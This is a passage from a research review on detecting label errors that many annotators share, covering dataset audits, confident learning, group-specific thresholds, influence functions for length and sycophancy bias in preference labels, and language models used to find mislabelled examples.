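The clearest shared error in the dataset is the labeling of placeholder pages that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". These pages belong to no category, but 375 of the 494 pages containing the phrase "image not available" are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. A detector that flags labels that conflict with the prediction could catch the 11 pages with other labels but would miss the 43 labeled "advertisement", although all 54 labels are wrong.

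Most of the other errors appear to be less uniform. The reviewers' counts imply that only about one memo in eight was labelled "letter". If those memos had been a random selection, an accurate model should have contradicted their labels, as in the earlier example where 10% of labels were flipped at random. The low recall for letters suggests that the mislabelled memos looked more like letters than other memos do. The audit can't confirm this because it didn't measure how often each recognisable kind of memo was mislabelled.

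For some kinds of page, the auditors chose the correct category by counting which label was more common. Cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages in their initial sample and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so the auditors assigned cheques to "budget". About 30% of the cheques in that sample therefore had the wrong label. Such errors can escape detection even when most of the labels are correct. In the earlier example with 100 unusual items, confident learning stopped finding the errors once raters mislabelled more than about 20% of those items.

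Separate evidence indicates that the models learned the dataset's mistakes. After training on the original labels, LayoutLMv3 correctly classified 83.7% of 1,002 pages from other sources. After the auditors corrected or removed the wrong labels and retrained it, it correctly classified 97.2%. Almost all of the improvement was on handwritten pages. Versions trained on the original labels got 16% to 31% of these right, compared with 93% for versions trained on the corrected labels.

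The audit is limited evidence about raters who share a bias, for several reasons. Its labels came from the archive's own tags, which library staff probably applied, not from a group of raters who judged the same pages. Many errors arose because nobody had defined the categories, and a label counts as wrong only under criteria that the auditors wrote years later. Applying those criteria also took judgement. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the reviewers' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

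The audit also had no comparison with random errors, so we can't tell how much of the low recall was due to the pattern of the errors. Testing this would require adding random errors to the corrected labels at the same rate and running the same detector. Northcutt and colleagues measured 86% recall on CIFAR-10 when 20% of labels had class-conditional errors, but they used small photographs and a different model.

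### Errors by crowd workers

In an older study of text, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) made the kind of comparison that the audit lacks. They used tweets in which experts had labelled the part of speech of 26,435 words and symbols. Crowd workers had later labelled the same tweets, so the researchers could replace some of the experts' labels with mistakes that people had really made.

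The dataset has two versions. In one, 5% of the labels were wrong, and most of the errors came from individual workers who disagreed with the experts. In the other, every label was the crowd's majority choice, which differed from the experts' label 20.5% of the time. The majority version is closer to a dataset with shared errors, because each wrong label had won a vote. Some of its errors may still be on items that have nothing recognisable in common, and some of the disagreements could reflect grammatical conventions that the workers didn't know.

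To detect errors, Chong and colleagues trained a language model called DeBERTa on the noisy labels and ranked the labels by their loss. Their best detector averaged the predictions of three such models. The table compares it with checking labels at random:

| Labels checked | Individual errors found | By chance | Majority errors found | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as there are errors | 66% | 5% | 48% | 20.5% |
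| Twice as many | 88% | 10% | 65% | 41% |

Someone would have to check a tenth of the dataset to find 88% of the individual errors, and about two fifths of it to find 65% of the majority errors. The different error rates complicate this comparison, because a detector has less room to improve on chance when errors are common. But the gap remains after adjusting for this: with as many checks as there were errors, the detector achieved about 64% of the possible improvement over chance for individual errors and 35% for majority errors.

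Using a better model also helped much less with majority errors than with individual errors. As a baseline, the researchers applied confident learning to a small neural network. When the number of checks equalled the number of errors, this baseline found 36% of the individual errors and 44% of the majority errors. Switching to the DeBERTa detector raised the share of individual errors found by 30 percentage points, but the share of majority errors by only 4. A more capable model can recognise more mistakes that contradict the rest of the labels, but it can also learn the crowd's habits more accurately.

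The models' accuracy shows the same effect. Those trained on the majority labels matched 89.3% of the crowd's labels in the test data but only 82.0% of the experts' labels. Those trained with 5% individual errors matched 89.3% of the noisy test labels and 92.8% of the experts' labels. A developer who had only the noisy labels would have measured the same accuracy for both sets of models, although the second set was nearly 11 points more accurate on the experts' labels.

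Chong and colleagues also corrected as many labels as there were errors, taking those their detector ranked most suspicious. In the version with individual errors, this brought the measured accuracy to within 0.1 points of the true accuracy. In the majority version, the measured accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 88.5%, which was still 6.5 points too high.

To compare kinds of error at the same rate, the researchers plotted the losses when 5% of labels were wrong. Random and class-based errors had distinctly high losses, while the losses of human errors overlapped much more with those of correct labels. They summarised the separation with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of losses would have to move on average to match the other:

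| Source of the errors | Distance from correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.62 |
| Random choice by class | 5.23 |
| Individual dissenting labels | 4.02 |
| Individual dissenting workers | 3.44 |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 |

This is good evidence that human errors of any kind are harder to distinguish from correct labels than artificial errors are. It is also good evidence that errors made by the crowd as a whole are harder still, as we would expect if a model learns the mistakes that people share.

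The team also looked for natural errors in IMDb film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". They asked five crowd workers to judge each flagged review and counted the label as wrong unless at least three agreed with it. By this standard, 69% of the 1,310 labels flagged by the DeBERTa detector were wrong, compared with 41% of those flagged by confident learning. But the workers agreed on a replacement for only about a quarter of the labels the DeBERTa detector flagged. The test also can't reveal a misreading that the workers share with the original source of the label, because they would vote to keep the wrong label.

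For the film reviews, the distance between the losses of wrong and correct labels was 2.67, close to the figure for the crowd's majority errors. Even this may be too high, because the calculation included only errors that a detector had already flagged, so natural errors with low losses had little chance of being counted.

### Errors in photographs

Detectors have done considerably better on mistakes in photographs. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, tested several detectors on four kinds of error in CIFAR-10:

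- For symmetric errors, they changed labels to a different class at random.
- For asymmetric errors, they changed the selected labels in each class to one fixed wrong class.
- For confidence-based errors, they trained a model on the correct labels and gave each selected photograph the wrong class that the model considered most likely. These errors are instance-dependent.
- For human errors, they used the labels of a single annotator from CIFAR-10N.

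They reported the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The table includes confident learning and the team's own detector, SEMD, which applies confident learning to a simple classifier built on a pre-trained image model. The last column gives the score for flagging every label, calculated from the error rate:

| Kind of error | Wrong labels | Confident learning | SEMD | Flagging everything |
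|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 60% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Asymmetric | 30% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Confidence-based | 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| One human annotator | 17% | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

We can't tell from these scores which kind of error is hardest to detect, because the share of wrong labels changes too. For example, the score of 0.77 for symmetric errors is barely better than the score from flagging every label.

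The result for human errors is more informative. Two other detectors scored 0.88 and 0.91 on them, so all four found most of one annotator's mistakes without flagging many correct labels. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' evidence that CIFAR-10N contains few shared errors, even though its errors depend on the photographs. Detectors can therefore still work well on instance-dependent noise.

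On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 40% of the annotator's labels were wrong, and the same four detectors scored between 0.74 and 0.77. SEMD scored lowest. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that its predictions were more like the annotator's than the other detectors' predictions were.

The researchers came closest to testing shared errors when they varied the share of confidence-based errors from 10% to 60%. SEMD performed best up to 40%. At 60%, every detector that relied on the dataset's labels did much worse than a classifier that had never trained on them. At that rate, a photograph of a cat that looks like a dog is more likely to be labeled "dog" than "cat".

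This supports the argument that detection fails when a mistake becomes more common than the correct label. But the setting is artificial, because the researchers used a model to choose the mistakes, which affected 60% of all photographs. A real shared error might affect one kind of item in an otherwise accurate dataset. The researchers also decided when to stop training the neural networks by using correctly labelled validation images, which people searching an unchecked dataset usually don't have.

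### What benchmarks count as an error

Benchmarks that compare many detectors give a less clear picture, partly because of how they define and score errors. Klie and colleagues warned that randomly injected errors are often easier to detect than human ones, and their tests on nine English-language datasets supported this. They ranked labels by model confidence in two datasets with almost the same error rate, about 5%, and measured average precision, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method scored 0.98 on random errors in part-of-speech labels, but only 0.17 on human errors in CoNLL-2003's labels for the names of people, places and organisations.

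These datasets differ in their tasks as well as in the kind of error. The same method scored 0.27 on random errors in film reviews and 0.68 on human errors in questions about flights. So random errors can be hard to find when the task is hard for the model, and human errors can be fairly easy.

Some of the datasets with human errors also favour detectors. The known errors in CoNLL-2003 are mostly labels that an earlier ensemble of models flagged and people then corrected, and those in the IMDb reviews are labels that confident learning flagged. If the earlier detector missed a wrong label, the benchmark treats that label as correct and does not penalise a new detector for missing it too. Recall on such datasets is therefore likely to be overstated. The reviews of RVL-CDIP and the tweets avoid this problem because people labelled or checked every item.

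Scoring can hide missed errors too. In the benchmark by Goswami and colleagues, the best detector's score averaged 78.4 under uniform noise and 72.4 under instance-dependent noise across 16 datasets. This six-point drop may understate the loss in detection because the score is a weighted average that also gives credit for leaving correct labels alone, and correct labels are usually the majority. A detector that flagged nothing would average about 75.8 across the benchmark's error rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. AUM, which scores labels by their margin during training, scored within half a point of that on 13 of the 16 datasets under uniform noise. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how many errors a detector misses.

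Klie and colleagues sorted the known errors in CoNLL-2003 by how many of 16 methods had found them. They distinguished clear mistakes, such as labelling the Iberian peninsula as an organisation, from inconsistencies, where similar items had different labels. Most of the inconsistencies involved sports teams, which annotators had sometimes labelled as places and sometimes as organisations. Inconsistencies made up about half of the errors that at least eight methods found, but around three quarters of those that fewer than four methods found. Klie and colleagues explain that these inconsistencies were too frequent for a method to recognise as errors from the noisy labels alone.

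Different methods were good at finding different kinds of error. Among errors of medium difficulty, which four to seven methods found, ranking by model confidence found 94% of the clear mistakes and 36% of the inconsistencies. Ranking by the entropy of each word's labels found none of the clear mistakes but 63% of the inconsistencies, because the annotators had labelled the same names in different ways.

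## Does it help to tell the detector which bias to look for?

Naming a suspected bias can help a detector a great deal if the suspicion is right. A detector can't tell a shared error from a correct label using only the items and their labels, but developers often know more. Someone who has read a few hundred comparisons may suspect that the raters favour long answers, or that they judge insults more leniently when the target is elderly.

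The two main ways to tell a detector about a suspected bias use group labels or a reference set. Group labels record which group each item belongs to, so that the detector can treat the groups separately. A reference set is a small set of examples that have trusted labels and are chosen to contradict the bias.

### A separate threshold for each group

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) adapts confident learning to datasets where the error rates differ between groups, such as age groups. The method, DeCoLe, splits the dataset by group, then trains a classifier and calculates thresholds separately for each group.

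Suppose a dataset has two groups, A and B, and two classes. An ideal model gives every item the probability with which raters label that kind of item "positive":

| Kind of item | Number | Wrong labels | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, truly positive | 100 | 40 | 0.60 |
| A, truly negative | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| B, truly positive | 200 | 10 | 0.95 |
| B, truly negative | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |

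Ordinary confident learning averages over all 295 items labelled "positive":

t = (60 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.05 + 190 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.20) / 295 ≈ 0.76

Group B supplies most of these items, so its high scores set the threshold. A's positives score only 0.60, and the detector misses all 40 of their wrong labels. It finds the other 55 errors in the dataset and flags no correct labels. Correcting the flagged labels would leave B with no errors, but 40% of A's positives would still be labeled "negative".

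DeCoLe calculates the threshold for A from A's items alone:

t_A = (60 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.05) / 65 ≈ 0.56

A's positives now reach the threshold, and the method finds all 95 errors in the two groups.

A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would also find all the errors. It would average the error rates across the groups and give every positive item a probability of 0.83, which is above its threshold of 0.73. But removing the group feature from the data rarely prevents a model from telling the groups apart, because other features, such as the words of a post, usually reveal the group.

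### What has to hold within each group

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, give conditions under which the method finds the wrong labels in a large dataset. Both error rates in each group must be below 50%, and the model's probabilities must be ideal or have errors of a limited kind. If the probabilities are ideal, the two rates within a group need only sum to less than 100%, which is the weaker condition for ordinary confident learning.

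Naming the group can therefore expose a mistake that most raters make. If raters labelled 60% of A's positives as negative, those items would score 0.40 and A's threshold would fall to 0.36, so DeCoLe would find all 60 errors. The evidence against the wrong labels comes from the 40 positives that raters labelled correctly, because raters still label A's positives "positive" far more often than A's negatives.

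But DeCoLe still assumes that errors within a group depend only on the true class. Suppose that 40 of A's 100 positives are sarcastic posts, and that raters label all of these negative and the other 60 positive. The group's error rates are still 40% and 5%, but the model can learn that sarcastic posts in A are labeled "negative". It gives those posts a probability of zero for "positive", while the threshold rises to about 0.93, so DeCoLe misses all 40 errors.

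Putting the sarcastic posts in their own group wouldn't help either, because they all belong to the same class. To give the detector a contrast to learn from, a group needs items of both classes, and raters must label the two classes differently at least some of the time. Li and colleagues (2023) leave errors that depend on other features to future work.

The groups can consist of answer pairs instead of people. Suppose 400 pairs are split into two equal groups by whether the first or second answer is longer, and in each group the first answer is better in 100 pairs and the second is better in the other 100. Suppose also that raters choose the worse answer 56% of the time when it is longer, as the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* did, and 10% of the time when it is shorter. They would then mislabel 132 pairs.

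With an ideal model, ordinary confident learning finds only 20 of the 132 errors, all on pairs where the longer answer is better. Both of its thresholds are 0.66. When the shorter answer is better, the model gives it a probability of 0.44 and the longer answer 0.56, so neither reaches its threshold. With separate thresholds depending on which answer is longer, the detector finds all 132 errors. For example, when the first answer is longer, the threshold for "second" falls to 0.38, so pairs whose second answer is better pass it with their probability of 0.44.

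This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model can learn to recognise the better answer from labels that are often wrong, and that the bias is equally strong in every pair in a group. *PARIKSHA* found that raters' length bias varied with the difference in length between the two answers, so a user would probably need several narrower groups.

### Tests of DeCoLe

For their first test, Li and colleagues created 10,000 artificial items with two numerical features and put 70% of them in a majority group. They used the error rates from the example above, with the minority in place of A. They also made the classes differ mainly in one feature for the minority and in the other for the majority. The classifier was a logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight line.

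DeCoLe had higher precision and recall than ordinary confident learning in both groups, and the gain was larger for the minority. Ordinary confident learning left a higher share of the minority's true positives labeled "negative" than removing labels at random did, and it also removed many of the minority's correct "positive" labels. A single straight line fitted to both groups follows the majority, so it misclassifies many minority items.

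This clearly shows how a pooled detector can fail a small group, but it probably overstates the benefit of separate classifiers, because a more flexible model could fit both groups at once. That model would still have the threshold problem, which occurs even with an ideal model.

The second test used social media posts about young adults or seniors. The observed label was the answer to a single survey question about whether the post was hate speech. The researchers treated a more elaborate measure as the true label. It combined ratings on eight aspects of each post, such as whether it humiliates someone or incites violence, and left out inconsistent raters. DeCoLe found a larger share of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, with similar precision. It also left fewer hateful posts labeled "not hate speech" for both age groups.

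This is better evidence because people made the errors without prompting. However, the observed and "true" labels come from the same data-collection project, so a prejudice its raters share could affect both and go unnoticed.

The 2025 paper again reports higher recall on hate speech, with the largest gains for the type of error that affects some groups more than others. Li and colleagues explain that such tests are rare because the dataset must contain the observed labels, better labels and the group of each item. Privacy concerns often rule out including the group, which also limits where developers can use the method.

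The choice of measures makes the 2025 results harder to interpret. Besides recall, they include the share of correct labels among those DeCoLe doesn't flag, which barely changes when a detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a detector finds 80 of them. If it flags nothing else, 97.8% of the unflagged labels are correct. If it also flags 300 correct labels, that share is still 96.8%, although only 21% of its flags are right.

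### Comparing what a detector flags in each group

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses groups to look for a pattern in the errors. It applies confident learning to images in which annotators have outlined an object, so every pixel is labelled "inside" or "outside". It uses one model and one pair of thresholds for the whole dataset, then compares how much the detector flags in each group and whether the suspect outlines are too large or too small.

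In the main experiment, the researchers used 30,000 photographs of faces with outlines. They left the men's outlines alone and shrank some of the women's. The flagged error rate for men stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no outlines shrunk to 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half shrunk. The audit also correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small.

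When the researchers shrank all of the women's outlines, the signal weakened because the model had learned the smaller outlines. Measured against the original outlines, the model was 21.0 points less accurate for women than for men, versus 5.5 points when half the women's outlines were shrunk. Yet the number of pixels flagged as wrongly left outside fell from 86.4 million to 26.9 million. This is direct evidence that a detector can find fewer errors as a mistake becomes more common. Parikh and colleagues conclude that such an audit suits moderate bias but underestimates severe bias.

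They restored much of the lost accuracy by adding information about which group had the better outlines. They trained a model to adjust its internal features to each group, then made it treat every new image as if it came from the better group. With all of the women's outlines shrunk, the accuracy gap fell from 21.0 to 8.9 points, and the number of pixels flagged as wrongly left outside rose to 92.7 million. We can't tell from the counts how many of those pixels were really wrong, but we would expect an increase if the detector had recovered many of the errors.

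This remedy depends on choosing the right group as the standard. When the researchers instead chose it automatically, taking the group with the lower loss early in training, the gap fell only to 16.1 points. A low loss can also mean that a group's images are easier, so they recommend an expert check. If the outlines are biased in every group, the model will reproduce the bias.

Results from other images show that a difference between groups is hard to interpret. In a set of 2,394 photographs of skin lesions, the flagged error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. The outlines may be worse on darker skin, the lesions may be harder for the model to detect, or the annotators may have outlined them in a different style. In a set of cell images, changing the style of the outlines affected only about 4% of pixels, and the flagged rate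 hardly changed.

### Scoring labels against a reference set

A reference set can help even when the dataset has no useful groups. One way to use it is with an influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. If the change would make the model worse on the reference set, the example's label is suspect. The score of a training example d is

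I(d) = −∇L_ref(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the gradient ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss on example d with respect to each of them. The matrix H measures how sharply the average training loss curves around θ, so −H⁻¹∇ℓ is the rate at which the parameters would move if d had more weight. Multiplying this by the slope of the reference loss, ∇L_ref, gives the effect on that loss. A positive score means the label raises it.

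Suppose a reward model has only one parameter, a weight for length, and every pair contains a long answer and a short one. Raters chose the long answer in 75% of pairs, so the trained model gives the long answer a probability of 0.75. The reference set is a single pair whose trusted label is the short answer.

1. The slope of the loss on the reference pair is 0.75.
2. The slope of the loss on a training pair is −0.25 if the label is "long" and 0.75 if it is "short".
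3. The curvature H is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
4. A "long" label therefore scores −0.75 × (−0.25) / 0.1875 = 1, and a "short" label scores −0.75 × 0.75 / 0.1875 = −3.

If raters had chosen the long answer in 99% of pairs, a "long" label would have a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.29, and a detector that ranks by loss would be even less likely to flag it. The label's influence score would still be 1, because the evidence comes from the reference pair and doesn't weaken as more training labels share the bias.

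The example also shows the score's main weakness. Every "long" label scores 1, even on pairs where the long answer is better. A real reward model has millions of parameters and can respond to qualities besides length, which should separate some of the correct labels from the wrong ones. But the score still measures conflict with the reference set, and correct labels can conflict with it too.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested the idea on images. They trained a network to tell handwritten fours from nines after changing 20% of the nines' labels to "four". They then scored every training label by its average influence on the test images the network got wrong. At one cut-off, the method flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.40% of the others, which gives a precision of about 96%.

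In the chest X-ray experiment, they changed 20% of the positive labels for one condition to negative, and the changed labels again tended to have higher scores. The method didn't require naming a bias, but it did require test images with correct labels. Both experiments changed labels at random within a class, so neither tested mistakes tied to a recognisable kind of image.

### Planted biases in preference labels

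Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to preference labels. Their data came from a public collection in which people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers. In two separate experiments, they took 15,000 pairs and planted a bias:

- For length bias, they picked 20% of the pairs and made the longer answer the preferred one in each. This flipped 6.56% of all the labels, or about 980.
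- For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, they flipped 4.17% of labels, or about 630, in favour of the more sycophantic answer. Two language models had rated how sycophantic each answer was.

They then trained a reward model on each altered dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B, an open language model. The length reference set held 2,629 other pairs in which raters had chosen the shorter answer, and the sycophancy set held 171 in which they had chosen the less sycophantic answer. The labels in both sets came from the original collection, and the researchers selected the length set by comparing the lengths of the two answers. A user who suspects a length bias could build such a set without paying experts, though some of its labels may be wrong.

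The exact formula is impractical here because the researchers trained 42 million parameters, so H would have nearly two thousand trillion entries. They used an approximation that needs only the gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours, and calculating the scores afterwards took about 92 seconds. A user can keep the compressed gradients, so testing for a second suspected bias should take little more time than processing a new reference set.

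The table compares influence scores with four simpler detectors. AUC measures how well each detector separates flipped labels from unflipped ones, and 0.5 is chance. "False alarms" is the share of unflipped labels that the detector flags when it finds 80% of the flipped ones.

| Detector | AUC, length | False alarms, length | AUC, sycophancy | False alarms, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 34% | 0.711 | 51% |
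| Self-confidence | 0.616 | 64% | 0.585 | 70% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 67% | 0.533 | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 72% | 0.560 | 76% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 70% | 0.533 | 77% |

The last two detectors also used the reference set. They measured how far each training pair was from the reference pairs in the reward model's internal features. They did little better than chance, even when the researchers used the layer and settings that worked best, so having a reference set isn't enough. The detector must also connect it to what the model learns from each label.

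Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024, three worked examples and asked them which answer was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores found 5.3% more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, they found 14.8% more than GPT-4o and 11.9% more than Gemini.

Influence scores were clearly the best of these detectors, but to find 80% of the length flips, a reviewer would still have to check about 5,500 pairs, of which only about 790 would be flipped. For sycophancy, the reviewer would have to check about 7,800 pairs to find about 500 flips. These figures may be a little too pessimistic, because some unflipped labels were probably wrong in the original data and the experiment counts them as false alarms.

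The experiment is a weak test of shared errors because the researchers planted few errors. They left 80% of the pairs unaltered, so for most pairs with a helpful short answer, the dataset still recorded a preference for that answer. If raters shared the error, most of those labels would be wrong. The one-parameter calculation suggests that influence scores could still detect the errors in that case, but the experiment didn't test this.

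The comparison with self-confidence may also favour influence scores too much. The self-confidence detector seems to have used the reward model's probabilities for the same examples the model was trained on. After four passes through the data, the model could have memorised some of the wrong labels. Confident learning avoids this problem by using out-of-sample probabilities.

### What happens when the suspicion is wrong

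The result depends heavily on the reference set. When Min and colleagues replaced the concise reference pairs with 3,492 pairs in which raters had chosen the longer answer, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost an exact reversal. The labels they had flipped towards length now looked the most trustworthy, and labels that favoured short answers looked suspicious.

A reference set always makes some labels look worse than others, even if the suspicion behind it is false. Someone who wrongly believed that raters undervalued long answers would still get a list of flagged labels. The scores can't show whether the belief is correct, so a user needs to check a sample of those labels against the stated criterion.

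The reference pairs must also resemble the training data. With 145 concise pairs from a different collection, which had more varied questions and answers from a newer model, the AUC was 0.620, about the same as self-confidence achieved with no reference set. The size of the set mattered much less. Around 50 pairs from the same source were enough for length bias, and around 100 for sycophancy.

The researchers also tried correcting the labels. They flipped those with the highest influence scores, retrained the reward model and measured how often it agreed with the labels in two sets of comparisons:

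| Training labels | Agreement when the shorter answer was chosen | Agreement when the longer answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Highest 3.28% flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| Highest 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Highest 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

The last correction raised agreement on the concise pairs above the level for the original labels, and Min and colleagues suggest that it removed biases already present in the data. Some improvement on these pairs was to be expected, because they were also the reference set used to decide which labels to flip. Weighted by the sizes of the two sets, overall agreement rose only from about 47% to 49%, still below the 50% expected by chance. The correction moved the model towards shorter answers, but we can't tell from these figures whether it made the model a better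 judge.

The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Flipping the highest-ranked 6.26% of labels raised agreement from 55.6% to 71.9% on the less sycophantic reference pairs and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on the opposite kind. Across both sets, agreement rose from about 64% to 70%. These results have the same circularity, and the two sets together contain only 321 pairs.

### Flagged labels in the original data

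The strongest evidence for the method comes from labels that nobody had altered. Min and colleagues trained reward models on the original labels, took the 100 with the highest influence scores for each bias and added 100 random ones for comparison. Four people, two of them authors of the paper, then chose the more helpful and honest answer in each pair without seeing the original label:

| Labels checked | Judged wrong | Judged correct | Tie |
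|---|---|---|---|
| Length, highest scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, highest scores | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

For length, the flagged labels were more than three times as likely to be judged wrong as random ones. In one flagged pair, the user asked how long it takes to become a US citizen. The original rater preferred a long, rambling answer to a short one that gave the main requirements and a time estimate, though the researchers considered the long answer less accurate.

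This is good evidence that telling a detector about a suspected bias can help it find real errors. It doesn't show how many such errors the method missed. If the random sample is typical, about 13% of the 15,000 labels in the length experiment, or nearly 2,000, were wrong, and the check covered only the top 100.

The judgements may also reflect the checkers' own tastes. In the random sycophancy sample, the checkers rejected a third of the original labels, which suggests that they often disagreed with the original raters about what was helpful. If they liked concise answers more than the raters did, they would have judged many of the flagged length labels wrong for that reason alone. A stricter test would use a criterion such as factual correctness and have people look up the facts.

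### Using an expert's labels instead

A user who doesn't know which bias to suspect can ask an expert to label a small set of ordinary examples. Min and colleagues simulated this with 8,218 pairs of answers that people had rated for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated expert, "Alice", labelled 432 other pairs by combining the four ratings with one set of weights. A simulated non-expert, "Bob", labelled all the training pairs using different weights. For example, Alice's weights penalised verbosity, while Bob's rewarded it.

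The researchers tried five versions of Bob, whose labels matched Alice's about 73% of the time on average. Bob was therefore wrong on roughly a quarter of the pairs, and all of the errors followed from one consistent rule. These errors are much closer to a shared error than the planted flips were.

They trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated each one's influence on Alice's set. They treated the half with the highest scores as probably wrong, and found the weights on the four ratings that best separated the two halves. When Bob adopted these weights, his agreement with Alice increased by 15.8%. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough for good results. Using distance from Alice's examples instead of influence made Bob's labels worse.

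The simulation suggests that trusted labels can reveal a bias that nobody had named, but real raters would be harder to correct. Bob and Alice gave each answer the same four ratings and only weighted them differently. A real non-expert may not notice that an answer is incorrect, and changing the weight on correctness wouldn't fix that.

### How benchmarks score the cleaning of preference data

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods for cleaning preference data across several datasets, language models and training algorithms. The true labels are unknown, so the benchmark can't measure precision or recall. Instead, it evaluates how well a model behaves after training on each cleaned dataset. The methods' effectiveness varied between datasets, models and training algorithms.

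This approach measures what developers care about, but it is a poor test of whether a method detects shared errors. A method may produce a better model by removing confusing examples, even if their labels were correct. And if whoever judges the trained models also prefers long answers, a method that removed length bias could appear to do harm. *Clean First, Align Later* recommends building a benchmark with some human-verified labels, so that researchers can measure detection accuracy directly.

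## Can a model that knows the task from other data find the errors?

A model that learned the task from other data can find errors that most raters share, because it never learned to predict those raters' labels. For example, a language model trained on medical articles may correctly label a claim about vitamin D as true even if every rater rejected it. Its answer then conflicts with a label that confident learning would accept. But the model can also be wrong on these items, either because it hasn't learned the dataset's categories or because it makes the same mistake as the raters.

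Consider again the dataset of 1,000 items in which raters labelled all 100 unusual B items as A and mislabelled 10% of the other 900 at random. Suppose a detector flags every label that differs from the answer of an outside model, which is right about 90% of the ordinary items. The result depends on how the model handles the unusual ones:

| Outside model's accuracy on unusual items | Shared errors found | Random errors found | Correct labels flagged | Precision | Recall |
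|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 81 of 90 | 81 of 810 | 68% | 90% |
| 10% | 10 of 100 | 81 of 90 | 81 of 810 | 53% | 48% |

Confident learning had a recall of 47% on this dataset. An outside model nearly doubles that recall, with some false alarms, if it classifies the unusual items correctly. Otherwise it barely improves recall, and testing it on ordinary items wouldn't reveal the problem.

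Developers can use an outside model in two ways. In zero-shot use, they describe the task and ask the model for labels without training it on the dataset. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on the dataset's labels, then look for labels to which the model still assigns a low probability. Fine-tuning teaches the model what the dataset's categories mean, but can also teach it the raters' mistakes.

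### Language models that haven't trained on the labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested zero-shot detection on four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with a source passage. They averaged the answers of two language models from 2023, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, over four differently worded prompts. Whenever the result differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example themselves without seeing either answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two:

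| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels found wrong | Share of disputed labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checking (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Overall, a little under half of the labels the models disputed were wrong. That share rose with the models' confidence, to more than two thirds when they gave their own answer a probability above 95%. In one such case, the source passage called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The reply "She is the nominee in 2016" had the label "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%.

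This experiment can't show how many errors the models missed. If the models agreed with a label, Nahum and colleagues counted it as correct, so a mistake that the raters and the models both made would go undetected. The method also favours the models when it compares their accuracy before and after the corrections, because with only two possible labels, every correction replaces the original label with the models' answer.

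A second experiment by the same team avoids both problems. It used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that five crowd workers and three experts had each scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence. The researchers treated the crowd's median score as the original label and the experts' median as the true one. They looked at cases where two newer language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, differed from the crowd by more than one point. At every level of confidence, the experts' score was more often closer to the models' score than to the crowd's.

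The SummEval result is more relevant to shared errors because each label combines five people's judgements. The crowd workers agreed with one another almost as much as the experts did (0.50 against 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet their median scores barely correlated with the experts'. We would expect this pattern if the workers shared a misunderstanding of the criteria, although the agreement and correlation measures aren't directly comparable. The experts may also have applied a different standard, in which case the models matched that standard rather than corrected a mistake.

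In other datasets too, some apparent model mistakes have turned out to be annotation errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets of English sentences translated into logical formulas. Human reviewers found annotation errors in about 42% of the items they checked in each dataset. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

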